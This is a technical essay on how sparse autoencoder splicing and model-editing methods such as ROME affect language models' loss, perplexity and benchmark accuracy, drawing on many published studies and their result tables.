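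In practice the uncertainty should be smaller than this, because E and α have to fit the same trained models, and a higher E usually comes with a higher α. If OpenAI had a model in the series with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, the conversion amounts to comparing the spliced GPT-4 with that model, and the exact formula hardly matters. The formula matters much more if no model in the series was trained with close to that much compute.

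Even with a perfect scaling curve, converting loss into compute makes small increases in loss look large. At an exponent of 0.05, a 1% increase in reducible loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. Loss recovered does the opposite and makes large increases look small. Gao and colleagues' SAE scored 98.2% by that measure, but if zeroing the activation raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, enough to raise perplexity by about 20%.

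Loss recovered also has little room to rise when it is already near 100%. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Gemma-2-2B SAE trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%. The score rose by only 0.2 percentage points, although the unrecovered loss fell by roughly 40%.

The GPT-4 result also applies only to short texts, because Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts in all their experiments. They found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, so the lost compute could well be greater in a long document. They acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviors to appear.

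More recent work on open models, such as Delisle and Tan's, measures in nats how much splicing raises the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE for every layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The increase in loss ranged from 0.070 nats at an early layer to 0.389 at the last.

Converting these figures would require a scaling curve for each family of models. On the invented curve, a splice that raises the loss by 0.10 nats is equivalent to cutting training compute to 15% if the exponent is 0.05, or to 39% if it is 0.10. A rougher method is to look for a smaller model with the same loss. Among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, a gap of 0.3 nats is roughly the difference between the model with 2.8 billion parameters and the one with 410 million, which took about a seventh of the compute. This comparison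 is valid only for losses measured on the same text, tokenized the same way.

### When reconstruction error predicts the loss

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the cheaper measure predicts the more expensive one. They kept the number of active features per token fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary. The rise in next-token loss then followed a clean power law in the mean squared error:

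ΔCE ≈ a·MSE^b

This power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and KL divergence followed a power law too. Someone deciding how large a dictionary to train can therefore rely on reconstruction error, at least within the range the experiments covered.

The relation between squared error and next-token loss differs between SAE designs. With 128 active features, TopK SAEs raised the loss of GPT-2 small less than three other designs did at the same squared error. The results for GPT-4 agreed, though Gao and colleagues were less confident in those runs. Comparing the designs by squared error alone would therefore understate TopK's advantage on next-token loss.

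The penalty that pushes feature strengths toward zero in ReLU SAEs explains some of this. Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's active features but recalculated their strengths to minimize the squared error. This improved the error and next-token loss of ReLU SAEs but closed only part of the gap to TopK. The remaining difference must come from which features the SAEs activate and the directions they learned. The random errors of equal size in GPT-2 small showed that an error's direction can matter as much as its size.

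The power law also fails when something other than dictionary size changes. If a TopK SAE uses many more features than it did in training, its squared error gets substantially worse, but the next-token loss worsens less. Across the layers of GPT-2 small, error and loss have no clear relation. The normalized error improves in the last two layers, yet splicing there raises the loss more than at any other layer.

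The first token of a text, where massive activations often appear, is another exception. At most layers of GPT-2 small, SAEs reconstruct its activation with very low normalized error, yet replacing that activation does more damage than replacing those at other positions.

Larger SAEs reduce the error, but slowly. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law for the SAEs themselves:

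normalized MSE = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. Raising C from a hundred-thousandth to a thousandth lowers the error from about 0.24 to 0.19. An SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of 0.15, if the curve held that far beyond the data.

The floor of 0.09 surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise, which no SAE of realistic size can learn. If so, some of what the SAE fails to reconstruct might be harmless to lose. But the fit can't show how much of the loss in GPT-4 comes from noise and how much from features the SAE hasn't found.

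### Does the gap matter?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how worrying the 10% figure is. Some take a large gap in loss as a sign that the SAE leaves much of the model unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which argues for SAEs trained on a single domain, lists the GPT-4 result among the failures of SAEs. It also cites work in which SAEs trained on chat data had features for refusing a request, a behavior that matters to users, but SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had none.

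The loss also matters for a more general reason. Almost any method can reconstruct activations if the range of texts is narrow enough. With only one activation to reconstruct, a researcher could call the whole vector a feature and reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything. Before we believe that the features are the ones the model computes with, we should therefore at least require good predictions on all kinds of text. A model has limited capacity and presumably reuses the same algorithms for many tasks. If an SAE works only on some of those tasks, explanations based on it may fail on a new prompt, which would be especially serious if they failed to detect deception. This objection also applies to the single-domain SAEs that *Resurrecting the Salmon* recommends.

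Other researchers reply that comparing a spliced model with a smaller one makes sense only if the spliced model is meant to replace the original. Explaining how a model performs one task, watching for a particular feature and steering don't require replacing it, and adding the error term back removes the increase in loss caused by splicing. Some also doubt that models rely on a small set of general algorithms. If a model's abilities come from a huge number of separate rules of thumb, narrow explanations may be the best anyone can get.

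A high spliced loss can also make the SAE seem to have lost more information than it has. Deshpande distinguishes information that survives in the reconstruction from information that the later layers can still use. Those layers have fixed weights that were trained on the original activations, so a newly fitted predictor might extract information from the reconstruction that the model itself can no longer use.

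How much the gap matters depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. If a feature responds to flattery and steering it makes replies more flattering, the missing part of the activation doesn't undermine that finding. Claims that something is absent are much more vulnerable, because someone who searches the dictionary for signs of deception and finds none has searched only what the SAE captured. The 10% figure is good evidence that GPT-4's SAE left out a lot, but it doesn't show what was left out. A spliced model can have the same average loss as a smaller model and fail at quite different things.

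### Reconstructions that lower the loss

A splice sometimes lowers the loss, which should rise if the splice only removed useful information. In *Prisma*, which presents a set of interpretability tools for image models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They put TopK SAEs on the token that gathers information about the whole image. At the last layer, the reconstruction explained 84% of the variance, yet the model's cross-entropy fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578, giving a loss recovered of 102.97%. Hugo Fry had seen a similar effect in CLIP's final layer in 2024.

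This loss measures image classification, so it isn't comparable with next-token loss. The splice also lowered it by only 0.004 nats. Zeroing the activation gave a loss of 6.9086, almost exactly what a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 1,000 categories, so the full gap between CLIP and blind guessing was only 0.146 nats. A ReLU SAE at the same place raised the loss to 6.7853.

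Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE may remove noise from the activation, but they say the mechanism remains unclear. The idea is plausible because an SAE can keep only what a few features can express, and what it drops may include interference that made the model's task harder.

Zeng and colleagues found a much larger effect in language models and believed it was new for SAEs. Their method, ScopeSAE, chooses a layer separately for each token. It runs the unaltered model, calculates how sensitive the next token's probability is to the activation at each layer, and then replaces the activation only at the layer with the highest normalized score. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this lowered the next-token loss by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10.

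The correct next token helps choose the layer, so the answer might leak into the test. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own most likely token instead, and the loss fell by 0.21 nats. This rules out such a leak, but the method still uses a prediction from a first run to decide where to intervene in the second, which isn't possible with an ordinary splice.

To explain the improvement, Zeng and colleagues split the SAE's error into a part along the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the probability of the next token fastest, and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33 nats, while adding the part along the gradient lowered it by 0.11. They conclude that the SAE improves predictions by discarding material that has little to do with the next token.

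The choice of layer wasn't enough by itself. When they applied the same rule to SAEs trained separately for each layer, the loss rose by 0.08 nats. The effect did appear in all four models they tested:

| Model | Change in next-token loss (nats) | KL divergence (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.20 | 495 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −1.15 | 851 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.29 | 424 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | 200 |

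The KL figures are so large that they are probably totals over a text of 512 tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, that would be about 0.97 nats per token, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary TopK SAE. By this measure, the splice that improved the loss would have changed the model's predictions more than four times as much as the TopK splice, which worsened the loss.

Predictions also got worse at many tokens, which the average doesn't show. ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.44 nats where the original model's top guess was correct and raised it by 0.14 nats where that guess was wrong. Making a model more confident in its top guesses, including the wrong ones, would produce the same pattern. It would lower the average loss if enough of those guesses were right.

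Converting these gains into compute gives implausible results. On the invented curve with an exponent of 0.05 and one nat of reducible loss, a fall of 0.20 nats would be equivalent to training with 87 times the original compute. Compressing one activation per token is very unlikely to give a model the knowledge and skills that so much more training would.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to bring the spliced model closer to the original by retraining the SAE's feature directions with a penalty on KL divergence. They left the part of the SAE that selects features unchanged. The reported divergence fell from 495 to 98. Splicing in the SAE had lowered next-token loss by 0.20 nats before the retraining, but raised it by 0.07 nats afterward.

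## GPT-2 small and LLaVA-NeXT: benchmark accuracy with the reconstruction in place

Next-token loss is an average over every token in a text, but a benchmark answer often depends on one token. In 2024, Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom compared the two measures on GPT-2 small, using Bloom's residual-stream SAEs, which Gurnee had tested. Their benchmark was LAMBADA, a set of short passages from novels in which the model supplies the last word. People can usually guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, so the model has to use information from earlier sentences. The unaltered GPT-2 small answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Anders and Bloom then repeated the same questions, replacing one layer at a time with its reconstruction.

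### Similar loss, different accuracy

Splicing lowered accuracy appreciably at late layers but barely at early ones. The loss on these passages didn't rise steadily with depth, and was lower at layer 4 than at layer 3. It was about the same at layers 10 and 11, yet the model answered fewer questions correctly with layer 11 replaced. Bloom had earlier found a slightly lower loss at layer 11 than at layer 10 on ordinary web text, so someone choosing between the two by that measure would pick the layer with the lower LAMBADA accuracy. This is only one pair of layers, though, and with 1,000 questions, chance could shift a score by a point or more.

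Anders and Bloom also sorted individual questions into four groups, according to whether only the original model, only the spliced model, both or neither had answered correctly. The change in loss and the reconstruction error each had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, so neither measure would have identified the questions that the model answered incorrectly only after the splice.

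For example, suppose a passage has 80 tokens, and the splice lowers the log-probability of the correct last word by 2 nats and leaves every other prediction unchanged. That word is now about seven times less likely, so the model may well get the answer wrong, but the average loss over the passage rises by only 0.025 nats.

In some cases the spliced model answered correctly even though the probability of the correct word fell, apparently because the probabilities of the words the original model had preferred fell even more. The damage also varied by layer. The same question could become easier with one layer replaced and harder with another, and few questions were hard with every SAE.

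### Texts longer than the SAE was trained on

Bloom had trained the SAEs on stretches of 128 tokens. Anders and Bloom ran them on web text in stretches of 1,024 tokens and tracked the results by position. The SAEs worked normally up to about position 128. After that, the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the rise in next-token loss all increased sharply. The SAEs for layers 1 to 4 were the worst affected, while those for the last layers did not degrade until about position 200.

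GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector, and the SAEs were never trained on the vectors for later positions. Anders thought this explained most of the failure at the start of the model, where the activation is only the sum of these two vectors. He was less convinced that it explained the failures deeper in the model, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is a small part of each.

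The Children's Book Test gives the model 20 sentences of a story and asks it to fill in a missing word in the next one, so its prompts are much longer than LAMBADA's. GPT-2 small answered 41.9% of 1,000 questions correctly. It got almost none right with an early layer replaced, but kept about two thirds of its accuracy with a later layer replaced. On LAMBADA, replacing early layers had reduced accuracy less than replacing later ones.

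Measuring next-token loss on long texts instead of 128-token texts would have indicated the problem, because the loss on long texts rises most in the same early layers. A low loss can therefore be misleading either because loss and accuracy measure different things or because they were measured on different text, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

### LLaVA-NeXT

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which both causes may be at work. The researchers studied LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network converts these into image tokens, and a seven-billion-parameter language model processes them together with the text. The researchers trained SAEs on five middle layers of the language model, using 1.2 million captioned images.

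On held-out captions, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions recovered a share of the loss that was "fairly competitive" with SAEs for text-only models, whether the replacement was at image tokens, text tokens or all tokens. Three benchmarks then measured the model's accuracy with the SAEs in place: MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which ask college-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images, and A-OKVQA, which asks general-knowledge questions about photographs. Replacing the activations at image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing them at all tokens brought accuracy close to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

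Rajaram and colleagues take the small drop from image splicing as a sign that the SAEs capture visual features well, but another of their experiments weakens this evidence. They set the residual stream to zero at every image token, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions of the image, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect on their coherence. By that point the model seems to have copied the image information it needs into the text tokens. Three of the five SAEs sit at layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a very poor reconstruction of the image tokens might do little harm. However, the zeroing test measured only whether the descriptions were coherent, not whether they were accurate.

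The collapse in accuracy with all tokens replaced is harder to interpret. Rajaram and colleagues think the likely cause is the change in text, because they trained the SAEs mainly on captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks consist of complex multiple-choice questions. The SAEs also use only about five features per token on average, which may leave little capacity for unfamiliar material.

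The incoherent answers fit this explanation. A model that can't write a sensible reply is probably mispredicting ordinary words as well as the letter of the correct option, and that should raise next-token loss on the same kind of text. But the benchmarks also required the model to continue from its own output, which the loss on captions didn't measure.

To tell the causes apart, the researchers could measure next-token loss on the benchmark questions and their correct answers, with all tokens replaced:

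- If the loss rises steeply, the SAEs fail on this kind of text, and the loss on captions was low because captions are what they had learned to reconstruct.
- If the loss stays low while accuracy collapses, the average is hiding errors at the few tokens that matter, or errors are building up as the model writes.

Scoring the answer options by their probability, without letting the model write anything, would then distinguish between these last two possibilities. Another test would be to train new SAEs on a mixture of captions and multiple-choice questions and measure how much accuracy recovers. Researchers already do part of this for text-only models. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), for example, compares SAEs trained on different datasets by splicing each one into the model, testing it on all the datasets, and measuring variance explained and the change in next-token loss.

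### How much a change of text can cost

When an SAE's reconstruction is spliced into a text-only model, a change in the kind of text can barely affect the predictions or ruin them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and tested it on three other kinds of text. For each kind, they also trained a small extra SAE to predict what the first had failed to reconstruct, and added its output to the first SAE's reconstruction. Each extra SAE had 1,024 features, about five of which were active per token.

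| Text | Variance explained, original SAE | Spliced loss, original SAE (nats) | Spliced loss, with extra SAE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 71.9% | 2.39 | – |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 2.46 | 2.28 |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 4.72 | 2.06 |

The losses in different rows aren't comparable, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Chemistry has the lowest loss even though the SAE explains much less of the variance there than on web pages. The drop from the third column to the last is more informative. Unless the extra SAE made the model better than the unaltered one, the original splice must have raised the loss by at least that much. The drop is about 0.2 nats on UN debates and chemistry, and 2.66 nats on Russian, where the extra SAE reduced perplexity by a factor of 14.

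SAE reconstruction doesn't always raise the loss on Russian text so much. With a published SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the extra features lowered the loss on Russian by only 0.13 nats. That SAE explained 65.7% of the variance on Russian text, almost as much as on web pages.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) tested a milder change, from a mixture of web text and chat logs to Wikipedia articles. They averaged their results over SAEs for every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, loss recovered fell from 98.3% to 97.5%, and variance explained from 77.6% to 75.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, loss recovered fell from 99.1% to 98.2%, so the share of the loss that the SAEs failed to recover doubled. Their reconstruction score did not reflect this, since variance explained rose slightly, from 86.8% to 87.4%.

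Upadhyaya and Sikdar then used these SAEs, without the error term, to suppress features linked to harmful replies in several languages. For Hindi, a panel of language models rated only 76% of Llama's replies and 79% of Qwen's as fully fluent. They didn't report fluency with the splice alone, so some of the loss could come from poor reconstruction of Hindi text. But 98% of Llama's replies were fully fluent after a different change for Vietnamese at an earlier layer, so splicing doesn't necessarily reduce fluency outside English.

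### MMLU and HellaSwag with a layer replaced

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran standard benchmarks on spliced language models of three sizes. They also tried to repair the damage by adapting the model to the SAE. They added a product of two thin matrices, AB, to each weight matrix W. They trained only A and B, which together contain far fewer numbers than W, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU and on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description.

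| Model | Benchmark | Original | Spliced | Spliced and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

The standard errors are about half a point or less. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the splice removed about a fifth of the smallest model's score above chance, an eighth of the middle one's and a fortieth of the largest one's. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, lost the fewest points on MMLU but the most on HellaSwag, 4.3, so testing only on MMLU would have made it look almost unaffected by splicing.

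These drops in accuracy accompany fairly small increases in loss. Across all the Gemma SAEs that Chen and colleagues tested, adaptation closed 30% to 55% of the gap in next-token loss, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The original gaps were therefore at most about 0.38 nats, and most were probably much smaller. By comparison, splicing in Delisle and Tan's SAEs raised the loss of the two smaller models by 0.08 to 0.09 nats. An increase of that size raises perplexity by only 8% or 9%, but it might still accompany a drop of five or six points on MMLU.

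The adapted models also allow a rough test of whether an improvement in loss carries over to accuracy. On these benchmarks, lower loss went with higher accuracy. Adaptation closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap and recovered a similar but somewhat smaller share of the lost points, 26% to 33% on MMLU and 29% to 45% on HellaSwag.

Adaptation lowered the average loss but raised it at 37% of tokens. It also changed the models' MMLU scores when they ran without an SAE. Gemma-2-9B fell 1.2 points to 68.8%, while the other two models rose slightly.

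### Replacing several layers at once

Researchers who want to trace a computation through a model often need SAEs at several layers together, and the combined effect is hard to predict from results at single layers. Anders and Bloom replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstruction, then passed the altered activations at each later layer through that layer's SAE. They used only the first 100 tokens of each text, so context length doesn't explain the results. In most cases, the earlier replacement increased the later SAE's reconstruction error and the number of features it used. Layer 9's SAE performed worse whichever earlier layer they replaced, and layer 3's performed especially badly after they replaced layer 2. They had no firm explanation, and they didn't measure how replacing both layers affected the model's predictions.

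Chen and colleagues measured the next-token loss of Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs spliced in at several layers at once. With SAEs at three layers, the loss was 3.55 nats. With SAEs at five layers, it was almost 10 nats, which is worse than a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Assigning the same probability to all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8 nats. If each of the five splices had raised the loss by 0.089 nats, as Delisle and Tan's single splice did in the same model, and the increases had added up, the total increase would have been less than half a nat.

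The choice of layers matters as well as their number, since a set of seven gave a loss of 7.83 nats, lower than the set of five. Adapting the model to all seven SAEs reduced the loss to 2.78 nats. With three SAEs, adaptation reduced it to 2.45 nats, lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adaptation.

Some of the damage comes from what each SAE loses, and some from feeding later SAEs activations unlike any they saw in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. In a clean-input test, each replacement receives the activation from a run of the unaltered model. In an error-propagating test, it receives the activation produced by the model with the earlier replacements in place. A perfect replacement would do about equally well in both tests, so any difference comes from errors passed on from earlier layers.

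Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, ran both kinds of test on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. They reasoned that much of the activation at a later layer is carried over from earlier ones, so separate SAEs waste capacity on learning the same information repeatedly. They therefore fitted a linear prediction of each chosen layer from the previous chosen one and trained the later SAE only on what the prediction missed:

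r = h(later) − (A·h(earlier) + c)

Adding the SAE's reconstruction of r to the prediction from the earlier layer's reconstruction rebuilds the later activation. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity (78.0% to 86.4%, against 82.3% to 90.2%), but with clean inputs they always gave a lower next-token loss. At 320 features per token, their loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the unaltered model. When errors were passed on, ordinary SAEs did better with few features per token, and the new ones did better with 160 and 320.

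Poduval and colleagues also checked whether the costs of single splices add up. For a set of layers S, they calculated

OI(S) = ΔCE(S) − Σ ΔCE(ℓ)

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ in S, each replaced alone. Zero means that the costs simply add up, and a positive value means that the layers do more damage together than separately. The results for Llama suggest a large positive value, but for ordinary SAEs in Pythia-1.4B it was strongly negative, especially when they used few features. A plausible reason is that each of these splices was already destructive alone, and a later splice can't remove information that an earlier one has already destroyed. With at least 80 features per token, the new SAEs came much closer to zero, so their single-layer costs were a better guide to the cost of replacing all four layers.

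## GPT-J and GPT-2-XL: one edited fact that disables the model

A splice alters the activation at every token, so it almost inevitably affects everything the model does. Model editing, by contrast, is meant to change one fact and nothing else. In early 2024, researchers found that a single edit could leave a model unable to write a coherent sentence, and that the standard test for side effects could miss this completely.

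### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editing method responsible for this failure, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, stores facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored the original activation at one token and one layer and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

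Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs mattered more than attention at that token (up to 6.6 points versus 1.6), so ROME edits the MLP of one middle layer.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of this MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that W receives at the last token of the subject. The value Wk is the output, which adds what the model knows about the subject to the residual stream. To insert a fact, ROME first takes the average key k* over texts that put 50 different random openings before the subject, so that the edit will work in different contexts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing what the model predicts after the subject's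 name and the words "is a". Finally, it changes the weights:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from Wikipedia text. Among all the changes that make Ŵk* equal v*, this one disturbs the values of those ordinary keys the least. For any other key k, the output shifts by

(v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The fraction equals 1 for k* itself and should be close to zero for an unrelated subject. If the denominator were tiny, the fraction would be huge for many keys, and the edit would change the model's output on almost any text.

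### Reliability, generalization and locality

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, list the three usual criteria for judging an edit. Reliability means the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, and generalization means it also does so for paraphrases of that prompt. Locality means its answers about other facts stay the same.

To measure all three, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. It tests locality on neighbors of the edited subject. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle, and the model passes when it gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris" for them. An older dataset, zsRE, tests locality on random facts. Meng and colleagues found its locality score insensitive to damage, because it was between 23% and 25% for the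 unedited GPT-2-XL and for every editing method.

ROME did well on CounterFact. On GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, 99.9% of edits were reliable, and the model gave the new answer to 99.1% of paraphrases. It passed 78.9% of the neighborhood tests, down from 83.0% before editing. Some edits had disabled the model, but these averages didn't reveal it.

### A collapse in fewer than one edit in 200

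Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, looked at edits one at a time. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured perplexity on 50 sentences, because running benchmarks after every edit would have taken far too long. Even this scan took about 43 days on one graphics processor. It covered GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, a newer model from Meta, with edits from CounterFact and zsRE. Besides ROME, they tried three other methods:

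- fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight can move
- MEND, in which a second network predicts the weight change
- MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like update over several layers.

They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. Of these four methods, only ROME caused any collapses after a single edit, and only on CounterFact. It caused 77 in GPT-2-XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2, which is at most 0.4% of the dataset for each model. The edits look harmless. In the two older models, the subject of nearly every one is a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in an edit that changes Minecraft's creator from Microsoft to IBM. In Llama 2, most of the subjects are names that end in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

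For each model, Yang and colleagues then ran benchmarks on the copy with the highest perplexity. PIQA questions are about everyday physical tasks and have two answer choices, so guessing scores 50%. Guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and close to zero on LAMBADA.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, original | 68.4 | 70.8% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-2-XL, one edit | 179,838 | 52.7% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
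| GPT-J, original | 50.3 | 75.4% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-J, one edit | 184,391 | 51.9% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 37.3 | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, one edit | 7,751 | 50.9% | 26.1% | 0.1% |

At a perplexity of 180,000, GPT-2-XL predicts text worse than it would by giving all of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability.

### Two edits that locality ranks the wrong way round

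Two edits to GPT-2-XL, each changing a single fact, show how misleading locality can be. The first changes the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft, and the second changes the location of Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto.

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 68.4 | 70.8% |

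Choosing between the Motion and Vanderbilt edits by locality score would select the one that broke the model. The Motion edit has a perfect locality score, but it raised the next-token loss by 4.5 nats and removed almost four fifths of the model's advantage over guessing on PIQA. The Vanderbilt edit left the model's perplexity and accuracy almost unchanged, even though it has the worst possible locality score.

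A locality of exactly 0 or 1 suggests that each edit had only one or a few test questions. Yang and colleagues point out that such a small sample can't cover everything an edit might disturb, and that completing a short factual prompt tests little of what a language model can do. A badly damaged model may still produce the one word that such a prompt calls for.

Adding more questions is of limited help if the test only compares the probabilities of two answers. If the correct answer is "Seattle", a collapsed model that gives it a probability of 0.00002 and "Paris" 0.00001 passes, although it would almost never say either. If a collapsed model's preferences between the two answers are arbitrary, it should pass about half the time. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J with the original ROME, which collapsed the model, and it still passed 52% of the neighborhood tests. With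 a corrected version of ROME, the model kept working and passed 60%.

Averaging makes the problem even harder to see. Even if each of GPT-J's 85 collapses had reduced locality to zero, average locality across CounterFact would have dropped by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The locality score detected a real side effect of the Vanderbilt edit, since at least one unrelated answer changed. Perplexity on ordinary sentences did not show this change. Perplexity is a good test for general damage, but a poor way to detect a false belief that has spread to a few neighboring facts.

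Yang and colleagues also checked two older measures of the text that edited models write. Consistency, the similarity to reference texts about the new answer, was higher for the collapsed model (69 against 44). Fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, was only slightly lower (612 against 643).

### Perplexity in place of benchmarks

To find out whether perplexity could replace benchmarks more generally, Yang and colleagues prepared 23 edited versions of each model. Twenty had perplexities spread as evenly as possible between the original value and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They used whatever edits produced the right level. For example, one ROME edit raised Llama 2's perplexity to 9,613, while 18 fine-tuning edits raised it to 97. They tested all the models on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, and also tested Llama 2 on four subjects from MMLU and two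 question-answering tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0.

On every task, models with higher perplexity tended to score lower, and all the rank correlations were statistically significant. The correlations were weaker on Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0 because scores there fell to the level of guessing while perplexity was still fairly low, and stayed there as perplexity rose further.

Yang and colleagues recommend using perplexity to detect drastic changes in an edited model, but caution against using it to measure precisely how capable different models are. Their experiment supports only the first use, because a rank correlation over perplexities from 37 to 50,000 can be high even if perplexity can't show whether a model at 40 is more capable than one at 60.

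Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, ran a stricter test, making 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several methods. One was LoRA, which trains small added matrices; Chen and colleagues used it to adapt models to SAEs. Another was AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that restricts changes to directions that existing keys barely use.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU |
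|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 62.8% |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 60.5% |
| Random noise, most severe | 26.0 | 37.3% |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 29.0 | 62.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 30.7 | 27.5% |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 39.2 | 61.0% |

AlphaEdit and the cautious LoRA have nearly the same perplexity, but the AlphaEdit model is close to guessing on MMLU, while the cautious LoRA has lost no accuracy. The aggressive LoRA has the highest perplexity and still scores 61%, possibly because fine-tuning on short factual statements makes a model assign them more probability, which makes it worse at predicting ordinary text without removing the knowledge that MMLU tests. All of these perplexities are far below Yang and colleagues' threshold of 1,000, so their scan would have missed AlphaEdit's collapse.

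A model could also have a good MMLU score and still be damaged. Anand gave the models retrieved documents, some of them outdated or deliberately misleading, and asked about unedited facts. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, while the model with the cautious LoRA answered 47.1% correctly.

### A hundred edits in a row

People who maintain a model would want to correct many facts over time. Yang and colleagues therefore applied edits one after another to the same copy. They used the 107 edits that had made at least one model collapse, and, separately, 107 ordinary ones from the rest of CounterFact. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

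| Method and edits | Perplexity | PIQA | MMLU, four subjects | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 78.5% | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary | 37.5 | 78.0% | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary | 99.8 | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary | 2,170 | 57.6% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| MEND, ordinary | 44,600 | 51.6% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| ROME, hard | 119 billion | 54.0% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
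| MEMIT, hard | 68,500 | 52.6% | 24.7% | 0.1% |

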